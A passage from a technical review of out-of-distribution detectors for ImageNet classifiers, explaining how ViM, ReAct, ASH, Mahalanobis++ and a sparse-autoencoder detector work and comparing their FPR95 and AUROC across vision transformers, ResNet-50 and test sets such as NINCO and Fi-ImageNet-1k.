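The detector first shifts the features so that the constant terms $b$ in the final layer drop out. It then finds the directions along which the shifted training features are largest. For a ViT-Base, Müller and Hein keep 512 of the 768 dimensions, following the recommendation that came with ViM. The part of an image's features in the other 256 dimensions is the residual, $r$. ViM converts its length into an extra logit, as if there were a 1,001st class for unfamiliar images:

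$$z_0 = \alpha\lVert r\rVert, \qquad s_{\text{ViM}} = -\frac{e^{z_0}}{e^{z_0}+\sum_c e^{z_c}}$$

The constant $\alpha$ is the average maximum logit of the training images divided by their average residual length, which puts $z_0$ on the same scale as the real logits. Dividing the numerator and denominator by $e^{z_0}$ shows that ViM ranks images by energy minus $z_0$, so a high energy can offset a high $z_0$. When $z_0$ is 10, ViM assigns a 73% probability of being unfamiliar to an image with an energy of 9, and 0.7% to an image with an energy of 15.

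ViM should therefore miss OOD images whose logits are large enough to outweigh their residuals, and those whose features lie in the principal subspace. The plain white images it accepts on the ViT must belong to one of these two groups.

### Changing the features before scoring them

ReAct and ASH modify the features, pass them through the final layer again and compute the energy of the new logits. Both were developed on networks such as ResNet-50, whose features are never negative because the layer before them replaces negative values with zero.

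ReAct caps every feature at a limit $t$, replacing $\phi_j$ with $\min(\phi_j, t)$. In Müller and Hein's tests, the limit affects only the top 1% of feature values in the training set. The method is based on the assumption that OOD images produce a few abnormally large features, which make the network overconfident, so it is likely to miss OOD images that don't produce them. On a ViT, ReAct also leaves large negative features unchanged, although a large negative feature multiplied by a negative weight raises a logit just as much as a large positive feature multiplied by a positive weight.

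ASH keeps only the largest features of each image and sets the rest to zero, on the assumption that most features are unnecessary detail. The ASH-P version does only this. ASH-S also multiplies the remaining features by $e^r$, where $r$ is the sum of all the features divided by the sum of those it keeps. SCALE, a later method, multiplies all the features by the same factor without removing any. All three should fail to detect an OOD image whose largest features match those of an ImageNet class.

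Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, explain why the factor stops working on transformers. If no feature is negative, the sum of all the features is at least as large as the sum of the largest ones, so $r$ is at least 1. For example, if ASH-S keeps two of the features 5, 3, 1 and 1, then $r = 10/8$ and the factor is 3.5. With negative features, $r$ can take almost any value. Features of 5, 3, −2 and −4 give $r = 2/8$ and a factor of 1.3. If the last two are −4 and −6 instead, $r$ is −2/8 and the factor is 0.8, so the step shrinks the features it should amplify.

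The table gives their AUROC for each method, averaged over the OpenOOD sets.

| Method | Removes features? | Multiplies by $e^r$? | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy alone | No | No | 84.0% | 72.4% |
| ReAct | No, caps them | No | 87.2% | 79.1% |
| ASH-P | Yes | No | 85.4% | 22.3% |
| ASH-S | Yes | Yes | 89.7% | 22.7% |
| SCALE | No | Yes | 90.4% | 68.6% |

On ResNet-50, every method improves on energy alone. On the ViT, the two versions of ASH fall so far below 50% that a random OOD image usually scores higher than a random ID image. Removing features seems to cause most of the drop. A strongly negative feature can be good evidence for or against a class, and ASH deletes it along with the features near zero. The ratio cannot be the main cause, because ASH-P does just as badly without it, while SCALE uses it and loses only about four points.

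Guglielmo and Masana's own method, RAS, avoids both steps. It sorts an image's features by size and replaces the largest with the average largest feature of ID images, the second largest with the average second largest, and so on. This keeps the order of the features but gives every image the same set of values. With energy as the score, RAS reached an AUROC of 81.5% on the ViT and 86.6% on ResNet-50, though ASH-S and SCALE did better on ResNet-50.

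### Mahalanobis++

The Mahalanobis detector works well on some transformers and badly on others that classify just as accurately. Müller and Hein measured an FPR95 of 31.3% on NINCO for a ViT-B/16 trained with "augreg", a tuned mix of data augmentation and regularisation. The FPR95 was 58.2% for SwinV2-B, which has higher accuracy. They traced the difference to the length of the feature vectors, $\lVert\phi\rVert$.

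If each class really formed a Gaussian cloud with the shared covariance, the lengths within a class would be nearly constant, because a vector with about 1,000 random components has many chances for large and small values to balance. For class $c$ they would cluster around

$$\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma) + \lVert\mu_c\rVert^2}$$

where $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of the variances of the individual features. Müller and Hein drew artificial features from the Gaussians fitted to SwinV2-B and compared them with the real ones. The lengths of the real features varied much more, both within classes and between them.

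A shared covariance fits poorly when feature lengths differ between classes. Suppose the features of one class have a length of about 10 and those of another about 30, and the directions vary equally in both. The sideways spread is then three times as large in the second class, with a variance of 9 compared with 1. The shared variance is 5, which is too large for the first class and too small for the second. An OOD image 3 units to the side of the first class's mean has a squared distance of 9 under that class's own variance, but only 1.8 under the shared variance.

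Length also affects the score directly. Müller and Hein multiplied the SwinV2-B features of the NINCO images by different factors and left the ID features unchanged. Doubling the features made the detector flag every OOD image, while halving them made it accept every one. It also accepted every OOD image when the factor was zero, which put all their features at the origin.

That last, counterintuitive result follows from the number of dimensions. By construction, the average squared distance between a training image and its own class mean equals the number of features, which is 1,024 for SwinV2-B. For an ordinary photograph, small deviations in all 1,024 directions add up to this total. The difference between the origin and a class mean is just the mean itself, and if the resulting squared distance is below the usual total, the detector classifies the origin as ID.

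Images with little in them often have short features. A plain black image produces weak activations throughout the network, and Müller and Hein give this as the reason Mahalanobis often fails NINCO's synthetic tests.

Their correction is to divide each feature vector by its length,

$$\hat\phi = \frac{\phi}{\lVert\phi\rVert}$$

and then to compute the class means, the covariance and the distances from $\hat\phi$ in place of $\phi$. In the example with lengths of 10 and 30, both classes now have a sideways standard deviation of 0.1, the shared variance fits both, and the OOD image is three standard deviations from the first class again. Unlike cosine similarity, the detector still gives more weight to deviations in directions where a class hardly varies.

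Müller and Hein checked that the features fit the assumptions better after normalisation. Their measure of how far individual classes' variances depart from the shared variance fell from 0.26 to 0.12 on SwinV2-B. The ID photographs that the detector wrongly rejected also came from more of the 1,000 classes, up from 634 to 728.

The table shows the FPR95 before and after normalisation on OpenOOD's near and far groups.

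| Network | Near, before | Near, after | Far, before | Far, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 44 networks | 62.5% | 52.9% | 29.1% | 23.0% |
| SwinV2-B | 69.8% | 46.7% | 22.7% | 13.3% |
| ViT-B/16, augreg | 44.6% | 49.0% | 13.0% | 14.5% |
| ViT-B/16, augreg2 | 77.4% | 56.8% | 38.7% | 25.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.5% | 65.4% | 32.2% | 43.0% |

On average, normalisation lowered the FPR95 by 9.6 points on the near sets and 6.1 on the far sets. On NINCO, where contamination cannot distort the result, the reduction was 10.9 points. Averaged over all five sets, 41 of the 44 networks improved. SwinV2-B failed 10 of the 17 synthetic tests without normalisation and none with it. Normalisation hardly helped some networks trained only on ImageNet-1K, such as ConvNeXt-B, which went from 16 failures to 15.

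Two of the three exceptions are augreg ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Their feature lengths were already nearly constant, so there was little to correct. Bitterwolf and colleagues had reported good results for Mahalanobis with these same ViTs, but the advantage depends on fine-tuning. Augreg2 starts from the same pretrained weights and differs only in being fine-tuned with a different learning rate and different augmentations. It classifies slightly more accurately (85.1% compared with 84.5%), but without normalisation its near-OOD FPR95 is 33 points worse. Müller and Hein do not know why augreg produces such regular features.

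ResNet-50, the third exception, improved on the near sets and got worse on the far ones. Normalisation discards the information in the length, so Mahalanobis++ should miss OOD images that differ from a class mainly in length. In the two-dimensional example, dividing by the length moves the far image to within 0.07 of the ordinary photograph of class A, while the image between the classes ends up 0.46 away. Length may have helped identify far-OOD images on ResNet-50.

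### A sparse autoencoder on the class token

Oh and colleagues (April 2026) object that distances treat the features as a single block. Each feature in a ViT usually helps represent several unrelated things, so two images can be close for reasons that have nothing to do with their content. Their detector first converts the class token into a form whose parts are easier to separate.

For this they use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts a vector into a longer one that is mostly zeros and then reconstructs the original from it. Theirs expands the 768 features into 7,680 entries. A "Top-k" rule keeps the 128 largest entries for each image and sets the others to zero. They trained the autoencoder on the class tokens of ImageNet's training images to keep the reconstruction error small, with an extra loss term to reactivate unused entries. Training took about 17 minutes on one consumer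 graphics card and left the ViT unchanged.

Images of the same class tend to activate the same entries. A class activation profile is the average of these longer vectors over a class's training images. Oh and colleagues compared the top 5% of entries in each profile and found almost no overlap between most pairs of classes. OOD images activate the main entries of the class the ViT assigns them to, but more weakly and more evenly than real members of that class do.

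To score an image, the detector takes the class $c$ that the ViT predicts and looks only at the 15% of entries with the highest averages in that class's profile, which is 1,152 entries. It scales the image's values $h_i$ and the profile's values $\bar h_i^c$ so that each set sums to 1, and measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$P_i = \frac{h_i}{\sum_j h_j}, \qquad Q_i = \frac{\bar h_i^c}{\sum_j \bar h_j^c}, \qquad s_{\text{SAE}} = -\sum_i P_i\log\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

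Suppose a profile has three entries with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. An image with values of 6, 3 and 1 matches it and gets the best possible score, 0. An image with values of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 also gets 0, because the scaling removes the overall strength. An image with equal values gets −0.24. So the detector uses the evenness of OOD activations but not their weakness, and it would probably miss an OOD image that activates the profile's entries weakly but in the right proportions. It also ignores everything outside the 1,152 entries.

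Detectors should also have trouble with close relatives of an ImageNet class. The profiles of the Eskimo dog and the Siberian husky have a cosine similarity of 0.94, and a breed missing from ImageNet would probably have a profile similar to that of a related breed in ImageNet.

Oh and colleagues tested the detector on a ViT-B/16 with the five OpenOOD v1.5 sets. They also ran their own implementation of Mahalanobis++ on the same network.

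| Test set | Sparse autoencoder, FPR95 | Sparse autoencoder, AUROC | Mahalanobis++, FPR95 | Mahalanobis++, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (near) | 82.4% | 72.2% | 84.0% | 74.0% |
| NINCO (near) | 48.1% | 85.7% | 44.9% | 88.6% |
| iNaturalist (far) | 17.8% | 95.2% | 12.0% | 97.2% |
| Textures (far) | 30.4% | 91.1% | 31.4% | 90.6% |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 26.0% | 92.1% | 25.2% | 93.1% |
| Average | 41.0% | 87.3% | 39.5% | 88.7% |

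The sparse autoencoder has the lowest average FPR95 in the main comparison, which includes 15 older detectors but not Mahalanobis++. Relative Mahalanobis is second at 43.4%. The sparse autoencoder is best on only one test set, OpenImage-O, so its lead comes from steady results across the sets. Mahalanobis++ beats it on OpenImage-O and on average, but the sparse autoencoder has a slightly lower FPR95 on SSB-hard and Textures.

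The KL divergence does help detection. When Oh and colleagues kept the autoencoder but replaced the divergence with Euclidean distance, the average FPR95 rose to 44.8%, and with cosine similarity it rose to 57.5%.

Even the lead over the older detectors is probably somewhat overstated. The detector has three main settings: the number of entries, the number that stay active and the share of the profile it compares. Oh and colleagues chose them partly by their results on the benchmark, and the final combination of the first two had the lowest average FPR95 of those they tried. Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis have no comparable settings.

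## Which detector leads on each test set

The sparse autoencoder and Mahalanobis++ each do better on some of the OpenOOD sets, although both use the same ViT. In September 2026, Rozumnyi and colleagues similarly compared 21 detectors on 14 OOD sets. They ran every detector on EVA02-L, which has 305 million parameters and takes 448 × 448 pixel images, and they used the same ID photographs for every OOD set.

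### Twenty-one detectors on EVA02-L

The table lists the best detector on each test set, from easiest to hardest. An FPR95 of $p$ measured on $n$ images has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, the sampling error of a proportion.

| Test set | Lowest FPR95 | Standard error, points | Detector | Highest AUROC | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% | 0.1 | ViM | 99.8% | ViM |
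| OpenImage-O | 5.8% | 0.2 | Mahalanobis++ | 98.8% | Mahalanobis++ |
| 360OpenSet | 11.9% | 0.3 | ReAct | 97.0% | Mahalanobis++ |
| The ImageNet-21K classes of Galil and colleagues | 13.8% | 0.3 | Mahalanobis++ | 96.6% | Mahalanobis++ |
| NINCO | 16.9% | 0.5 | Mahalanobis++ | 96.7% | Mahalanobis++ |
| ImageNet-O | 18.0% | 0.9 | Mahalanobis++ | 95.8% | Mahalanobis++ |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% | 0.2 | NECO | 96.2% | NECO |
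| Textures | 21.2% | 0.5 | Mahalanobis++ | 94.1% | Mahalanobis++ |
| Places | 25.3% | 0.4 | NNGuide | 94.6% | ViM |
| SSB-easy | 30.0% | 0.2 | NECO | 92.1% | Mahalanobis++ |
| SSB-hard | 33.1% | 0.2 | ViM | 92.7% | ViM |
| Species | 40.2% | 0.5 | Mahalanobis | 88.4% | ViM |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 48.2% | 0.2 | NAC | 83.3% | GEN |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | 1.9 | Mahalanobis++ | 84.2% | Relative Mahalanobis++ |

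360OpenSet contains 360 classes that the ImageNet competition used in 2010 and had dropped by 2012. ImageNet-1K-OOD contains 1,000 classes drawn at random from ImageNet-21K. Bitterwolf and colleagues found ImageNet objects in 27% of the images they sampled from 360OpenSet and 32% of those they sampled from ImageNet-1K-OOD.

The detector NNGuide weights the energy score by how similar an image's features are to those of the nearest training images. NECO measures how much of the feature vector lies in the principal subspace, which ViM also uses. NAC checks whether individual features take values that are common among training images. GEN computes a kind of entropy from the largest softmax probabilities. Relative Mahalanobis++ is relative Mahalanobis with each feature vector scaled to length 1.

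Seven detectors each have the lowest FPR95 on at least one set, and the usual near and far labels do not predict which detector leads. ViM leads on the iNaturalist plants, the easiest set, and on SSB-hard, one of the harder ones. Mahalanobis++ leads on OpenImage-O and Textures, which OpenOOD v1.5 labels far, and on NINCO and Fi-ImageNet-1k, which are near.

The leading detector also depends on the measure. On six of the 14 sets, the detector with the lowest FPR95 is not the one with the highest AUROC. On Places, for example, NNGuide has the lowest FPR95 and ViM has the highest AUROC.

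The order of the sets from easy to hard is partly specific to EVA02-L. Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested DINOv3-7B, a ViT with 6.7 billion parameters that they left unchanged except for a new final layer. With the best detector for each set, DINOv3-7B had an FPR95 of 17.8% on Places and 38.4% on ImageNet-OOD, so Places was much easier for it than ImageNet-OOD, while the reverse order holds for EVA02-L. Fi-ImageNet-1k was the hardest set for all eight networks in their main comparison, by 7.1 to 18.2 points.

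### How large the leads are

Rozumnyi and colleagues give the scores of all 21 detectors only for Fi-ImageNet-1k. For the other sets they name the winner but not the runner-up, so the size of the lead is usually unknown. On ImageNet-1K-OOD, however, NAC's lead is at most 4.8 points. NAC has an FPR95 of 48.2% there, and relative Mahalanobis++ has 53.0% or less, because its FPR95 on each of the full older sets is at least 12.0 points lower than its 65.0% on Fi-ImageNet-1k.

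On Fi-ImageNet-1k itself, the detectors that lead elsewhere finish as follows.

| Detector | Sets where it has the lowest FPR95 | FPR95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k | Place among 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis++ | Six, including this one | 65.0% | 1st, tied |
| Mahalanobis | Species | 66.7% | 4th, tied |
| ReAct | 360OpenSet | 66.7% | 4th, tied |
| NAC | ImageNet-1K-OOD | 66.9% | 6th |
| ViM | iNaturalist, SSB-hard | 68.2% | 12th, tied |
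| NECO | ImageNet-OOD, SSB-easy | 71.8% | 16th |
| NNGuide | Places | 72.4% | 17th |

Mahalanobis++ and relative Mahalanobis++ tie for first. Thirteen of the 21 detectors are between 65.0% and 68.2%, a difference of about 21 photographs out of 655. ViM is at the bottom of that range, so its twelfth place is weak evidence of how it would do on another sample of such photographs.

NECO and NNGuide are further behind, by 6.8 and 7.4 points. NNGuide accepts about 48 more of the 655 photographs than Mahalanobis++ does. The standard error of that difference would be about 2.6 points if the two detectors' errors were independent, and it is usually smaller because detectors tend to get many of the same images wrong. NNGuide therefore leads on Places but clearly trails on Fi-ImageNet-1k, although the published figures don't show how large its lead on Places was. The same reasoning applies to NECO,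 which leads on ImageNet-OOD.

Rozumnyi and colleagues checked how much a set's small size affects a ranking. They drew 655 images at random from each of the other sets, ranked the 21 detectors on the draw, and repeated this 1,000 times. On EVA02-L, the average rank correlation with the full set was between 0.95 and 0.99, where 1 means an identical order. A set of 655 images can therefore separate good detectors from bad ones, though often not the first few from each other. They say that their tables do not establish the order of the top detectors.

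The margins are just as small on other networks. The best detector on Fi-ImageNet-1k leads the second best by 0.6 points or less on five of the eight networks, and the largest lead is 2.8 points, on DINOv3-7B. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K makes a bigger difference. In seven pairs of networks that differed in whether they had this pretraining, the pretrained network always did better, by 4.7 points on average.

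AUROC separates the detectors on EVA02-L much more than FPR95 does. ReAct and Mahalanobis both have an FPR95 of 66.7% on Fi-ImageNet-1k, but their AUROCs are 70.4% and 83.3%. They are tied for a user who wants to accept 95% of ID photographs, but Mahalanobis is probably the better choice for one who can reject more than 5%.

Removing images that contain ImageNet objects also changes which detector leads. Rozumnyi and colleagues repeated the test on the images that Bitterwolf and colleagues had confirmed as OOD in each of the 11 older sets, and the detector with the lowest FPR95 changed on seven of them. On Places, Mahalanobis++ (9.2%) replaced NNGuide, and on SSB-hard, Energy (24.0%) replaced ViM. However, the cleaned sets have only 151 to 383 images each. The standard error is about 2 points for the Places result and 3 for the SSB-hard result, so some of the seven changes may be due to chance.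 The detector with the highest AUROC changed on only four sets.

### Detectors that compare images with words

Much larger reversals occur among detectors for vision-language models. These models classify a photograph by comparing its features with the features of each class name, with no training on the 1,000 classes. NegLabel, one such detector, adds a second list of names for things outside the classes. With $t_c$ as the features of the ID names, $n_m$ as those of the added names and $\cos$ as the cosine similarity to the image, the score is

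$$s(x)=\frac{\sum_{c} e^{\cos(x,t_c)/0.01}}{\sum_{c} e^{\cos(x,t_c)/0.01}+\sum_{m} e^{\cos(x,n_m)/0.01}}$$

Dividing by 0.01 makes the score very sensitive to the best match. A name whose similarity is 0.02 higher counts about seven times as much. An image therefore gets a low score if even one added name fits it better than every ImageNet class.

Rozumnyi and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the added names. The original method takes words from WordNet that are far in meaning from every ImageNet class, and they used 5,000 of these. Their own version uses about 19,600 names, which they got by asking GPT-5.4 for 20 look-alikes of each ImageNet class. The table shows FPR95 averaged over the same eight models.

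| Test set | WordNet words | Look-alikes | Both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% | 40.4% | 5.2% |
| Places | 47.7% | 73.4% | 63.1% |
| NINCO | 44.9% | 50.4% | 40.7% |
| SSB-hard | 62.3% | 61.8% | 57.6% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 66.3% | 55.5% | 53.6% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 74.6% | 58.6% | 58.8% |

The WordNet list is 39 points better than the GPT-5.4 list of look-alikes on the plants, but 16 points worse on Fi-ImageNet-1k. When GPT-5.4 generated new lists, the Fi-ImageNet-1k result varied with a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.5 points, which is too little to explain the reversal. The two lists are half a point apart on SSB-hard, which is best treated as a tie.

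All three columns use the same scoring rule, so a researcher who tested only on plants would have discarded the list that works better on close relatives of ImageNet classes. The best result with the look-alikes, 51.3% on SigLIP2, is well below 64.4%, the best that any of the 21 detectors reached on a conventional classifier. When Rozumnyi and colleagues used the true labels of the OOD photographs as the added names, the average FPR95 fell to 13.8%. Nobody could do this in practice, but it shows how much the results depend on which names are added.

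Without added names, the differences are smaller. Liang and colleagues tested several detectors on CLIP with a ViT-B/16. These included the maximum logit and MCM, which applies MSP to the similarities with class names. The maximum logit had a lower FPR95 on ImageNet-OOD, 75.9% against 81.0%. On NINCO the two differed by 0.3 points. MCM was 1.3 points better on ImageNet-O, but that set has only 2,000 images and each rate has a standard error of about one point, so this is weak evidence that the ranking reverses.

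LogitGap subtracts the average of the other high logits from the highest one. In the paper that introduced it, one version had the best AUROC on all three test sets, but the leader by FPR95 was different on each. That version of LogitGap was first on ImageNet-O. GL-MCM, which compares both the whole image and parts of it with the class names, was first on NINCO, and the maximum logit with altered text prompts was first on ImageNet-OOD.

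### Near and far averages in OpenOOD v1.5

The OpenOOD v1.5 results are from 2023 and do not include Mahalanobis++ or the other recent detectors, but they are still useful because Zhang and colleagues also report scores for the detectors that did not lead. On a ResNet-50, ViM had an average AUROC of 92.68% on the far sets, compared with 85.23% for MSP. On the near sets, ViM scored lower than MSP, with 72.08% compared with 76.02%. In the breakdown by individual set, the NINCO row is calculated from the near average and the SSB-hard score.

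| Test set | Group | MSP | ViM | ViM's lead, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | Near | 72.09% | 65.54% | −6.55 |
| NINCO | Near | 79.95% | 78.62% | −1.33 |
| iNaturalist | Far | 88.41% | 89.56% | +1.15 |
| OpenImage-O | Far | 84.86% | 90.50% | +5.64 |
| Textures | Far | 82.43% | 97.97% | +15.54 |

The reversal is real, but two test sets account for most of it. Textures accounts for about 70% of ViM's lead on the far group, and SSB-hard for over 80% of its deficit on the near group. On a benchmark of only NINCO and iNaturalist, the two detectors would have scored about the same. The label "far" also doesn't guarantee that ViM leads. MSP was 0.6 points ahead on Places, which Zhang and colleagues tested but left out of the far group.

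The comparison may also favour ViM a little on OpenImage-O. Zhang and colleagues used 1,763 of the OpenImage-O images to help tune detectors with adjustable settings, then tested on the remaining 15,869. MSP has no settings to tune, so it could not benefit from using images from the same source as the test set.

The top ranks on ResNet-50 change less between near and far sets than the comparison of ViM with MSP suggests. ASH is first and ReAct second on both the near and far averages, but the order changes on some individual sets. ReAct beats ASH by 0.14 points on SSB-hard, and ViM has the best score on Textures. On the 288 Textures images that Bitterwolf and colleagues confirmed as OOD, however, the nearest-neighbour detector is slightly ahead of ViM, with an AUROC of 98.06% against 97.97%.

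On a ViT-B/16, relative Mahalanobis leads ViM on the near sets, at 80.09% against 77.03%, and trails it slightly on the far sets, at 92.60% against 92.84%. Relative Mahalanobis therefore loses a useful three-point lead on the far sets, but ViM's 0.24-point advantage there is too small to call a reversal, since a slightly different choice of far sets could easily change the order. Plain Mahalanobis has the same far average as the relative version, 92.60%, and is about a point behind it on the near sets.

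Such results hold only for the network tested. Plain Mahalanobis scored 79.04% and 92.60% on the ViT but only 55.44% and 74.25% on ResNet-50, where it was among the worst detectors. ASH and ReAct, the two leaders on ResNet-50, both perform much worse on a transformer.

### Easy and hard classes inside NINCO

Bitterwolf and colleagues compared 11 detectors on a ViT-B that takes images 384 pixels on a side. On the older test sets, which are contaminated with ImageNet objects, ViM had the lowest average FPR and relative Mahalanobis ranked sixth. On NINCO, Mahalanobis had the lowest average FPR at 27.5%, followed by relative Mahalanobis at 31.2% and ViM at 32.6%. The contamination may explain part of the change in which detector leads. The NINCO figures are averages over its 64 classes, with each class weighted equally however many photographs it has, and they can hide large differences between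 classes.

No detector and network in that study had a better average than Mahalanobis with a ViT, yet it fails almost completely on some classes.

| NINCO class | ImageNet class it resembles | Images that Mahalanobis accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | Sea lion | 98% |
| Cat-faced spider | Barn spider | 91% |
| Donut | Bagel | 84% |
| Chicken quesadilla | Burrito | 73% |
| Spaghetti bolognese | Carbonara | 69% |

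Most people would also find the seal and the spider hard, but not the donut. A detector that accepts 84% of donuts has a weakness that its average of about 30% hides. Switching to ConvNeXt rarely helps on the classes where the ViT fails.

The gap between two detectors also varies with the class. The maximum logit averages 37.8% on NINCO and MSP averages 51.9%. The maximum logit's 14-point lead comes mainly from the easier classes, so it would help little if most images were hard.

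### How much of the order carries over

Zhang and colleagues are more optimistic. They found that near and far AUROC rise roughly in proportion across methods, so an improvement on one group is likely to help on the other. For the 19 detectors they ran on the standard ResNet-50, the correlation between the near and far averages is 0.90.

Most of that correlation comes from detectors that hardly work. Four of the 19 (Mahalanobis, an ensemble version of it, Gram, and RankFeat) have near averages below 62%, and the same four have the lowest far averages. Among the other 15, the correlation is about −0.1. A poor far score is therefore a good reason to reject a detector, but among detectors that work reasonably well on ResNet-50, the far score barely predicts their order on near sets.

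Detector rankings agree much more closely between two near sets on a ViT. Rozumnyi et al. and Bitterwolf et al. both tested a ViT-B with ImageNet-21K pretraining and 384-pixel images, and 11 detectors appear in both studies. The NINCO figures are averaged over classes and the others over images, but this has little effect on the ranking. KL-Matching, one of the 11, compares an image's probabilities with the typical pattern for each class.

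| Detector | FPR95 on NINCO | FPR95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 27.5% | 69.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 31.2% | 70.2% |
| ViM | 32.6% | 73.9% |
| Energy | 36.9% | 74.5% |
| Maximum logit | 37.8% | 74.4% |
| ReAct | 38.5% | 78.5% |
| Cosine similarity with softmax | 45.0% | 77.7% |
| Cosine similarity | 46.0% | 78.5% |
| KL-Matching | 50.3% | 80.0% |
| MSP | 51.9% | 78.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 62.7% | 83.5% |

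The first three places and the last are the same on both sets, and the rank correlation over all 11 detectors is 0.91, even though the sets have little in common beyond being near-OOD. Researchers picked NINCO's classes by hand, mostly from wildlife photographs, while the contents of Fi-ImageNet-1k depended on labelling errors. The margins do differ, though. Mahalanobis leads MSP by 24.4 points on NINCO but by 9.1 on Fi-ImageNet-1k, so a user would still choose the same detector but should expect a much smaller gain over MSP there.

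Mahalanobis and its variants also lead on many networks. Rozumnyi and colleagues extended their test on Fi-ImageNet-1k to 30 classifiers. On 24 of them, the detector with the lowest FPR95 was one of four Mahalanobis versions (plain, relative, and each of these with normalised features). On 28, the detector with the highest AUROC was one of these four. The family has more chances to finish first because it makes up four of the 21 detectors. Still, on the eight networks of the main comparison, its best member was never more than 2.3 points behind the winner.

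No single version is that dependable. On NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that relative Mahalanobis had a lower average FPR than MSP on 22 of 26 networks, while plain Mahalanobis did so on only 15. With SwinV2-B, also a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, plain Mahalanobis had an FPR of 62.8% and ReAct 37.4%. With the ViT in the table, plain Mahalanobis did better, at 27.5% against 38.5% for ReAct. Normalising the features, as Mahalanobis++ does, closes most of the gap for SwinV2-B, at least on Fi-ImageNet-1k, where the FPR95 is 84.6% for plain Mahalanobis, 76.5% for Mahalanobis++ and 75.7% for ReAct.

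## Why the leading detector changes

On the ResNet-50 in OpenOOD v1.5, ViM outperforms MSP on the far sets but does worse than it on the near sets. Both comparisons use the same network and ID photographs, so the OOD images must cause the reversal. Changing the network can also reverse a ranking. On NINCO, Mahalanobis beats ReAct with a ViT but loses to it with SwinV2-B. Researchers have looked for explanations for both kinds of reversal, mostly in convolutional networks.

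### Covariate shift

Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD to keep covariate shift small, so detectors have to recognise its images as OOD mainly by their content. They ran nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K and compared the results on ImageNet-OOD with those on OpenImage-O, whose photographs come from Flickr. The table gives the average AUROC over the 13 networks.

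| Detector | OpenImage-O | Lead over MSP, points | ImageNet-OOD | Lead over MSP, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | | 79.8% | |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | +5.5 | 79.5% | −0.3 |
| ViM | 88.9% | +4.3 | 79.8% | 0.0 |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | +3.3 | 80.5% | +0.7 |
| Energy | 87.6% | +3.0 | 79.9% | +0.1 |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8% | +1.2 | 80.7% | +0.9 |
| ReAct | 82.7% | −1.9 | 63.4% | −16.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0% | −8.6 | 64.8% | −15.0 |
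| Nearest neighbours | 76.0% | −8.6 | 59.3% | −20.5 |

ASH-B is a version of ASH that sets every feature it keeps to the same value, and Max-Cosine removes the effect of feature length from the logits. All eight detectors do worse relative to MSP on ImageNet-OOD. ASH-B falls from first place to sixth, and no detector beats MSP by as much as one point.

The leading detector may change because ViM and ASH-B tend to flag particular kinds of images, which are more common in some test sets than in others. On a ResNet-50, Yang and colleagues picked out the images that ViM scored low and MSP scored high, and many of them looked like textures. The same comparison for ASH-B turned up images that looked like text. OpenImage-O seems to have more of both than ImageNet-OOD. A tendency to flag textures would also fit ViM's large lead over MSP on the Textures set.

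The two collections differ in more than style, however. ImageNet-OOD contains no organisms, and its classes went through a different selection, so some of the lost ground could come from what the photographs show. Yang and colleagues therefore compared semantic and covariate shift at equal distances from ImageNet. For covariate shift they used ImageNet-R, which has drawings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of 200 ImageNet-1K classes. They divided ImageNet-R into 100 groups by distance to the closest ImageNet photograph in the PASS features, as they had done with ImageNet-OOD. They then measured how well detectors on a ResNet-50 separated each group from ImageNet, and fitted a line to each collection:

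$$\text{AUROC} = \alpha + \beta \times \text{distance}$$

The intercept $\alpha$ is the part of the AUROC that distance does not explain. For Energy, its 95% confidence interval was 85.0% to 87.4% on ImageNet-R and 75.5% to 77.9% on ImageNet-OOD. The two datasets' intervals were also separate for ViM and ReAct, but overlapped for MSP. At the same distance, the newer detectors flag a drawing of a familiar object more readily than a photograph of an unfamiliar one. This comparison relies on PASS features to match distances, and those features may understate how unusual a drawing is for a network trained on ImageNet.

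In one example, a ResNet-50 correctly classified a photograph of an ostrich with nearly 100% confidence, and MSP, Energy, ViM and ReAct all scored it higher than 99% of ImageNet-OOD. Yang and colleagues then zoomed in on the bird. The network gave the same label with 98% confidence, and MSP still scored the picture above 95.3% of ImageNet-OOD, but Energy scored it above only 83.7%, ViM above 61.6% and ReAct above 61.4%. Larger tests gave similar results. With the threshold that rejects 75% of ImageNet-OOD, MSP also rejects 41.9% of the ImageNet-R images that the network classifies correctly, while ViM rejects 68.8%. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the rejection rates are much closer, at 18.0% for MSP and 22.2% for ViM.

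Yang and colleagues also tried seven detectors on five ResNet-50s with random, untrained weights. Such a network has learned no classes, so a sound detector should have an AUROC of about 50% on any collection. The detectors scored about 50% on ImageNet-OOD, but they tended to flag blurred ImageNet photographs as OOD and to score noisy ones and ImageNet-R images as more familiar than the originals. The scores can therefore pick up differences in how images look even when the network is untrained. This does not explain the other results, because with trained networks the detectors flag ImageNet-R images as unfamiliar.

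None of these experiments used a ViT. Results on the 384-pixel ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21K suggest that covariate shift matters less for that model. Mahalanobis leads MSP by 24.4 points on NINCO and still leads by 9.1 on Fi-ImageNet-1k, whose photographs come from ImageNet's own validation set. If covariate shift accounted for the whole lead, the lead should have disappeared on Fi-ImageNet-1k, as ViM's did on ImageNet-OOD. Covariate shift may explain some of the drop, but Fi-ImageNet-1k is also much harder, which narrows the gaps between all the detectors.

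### Misclassified ID photographs

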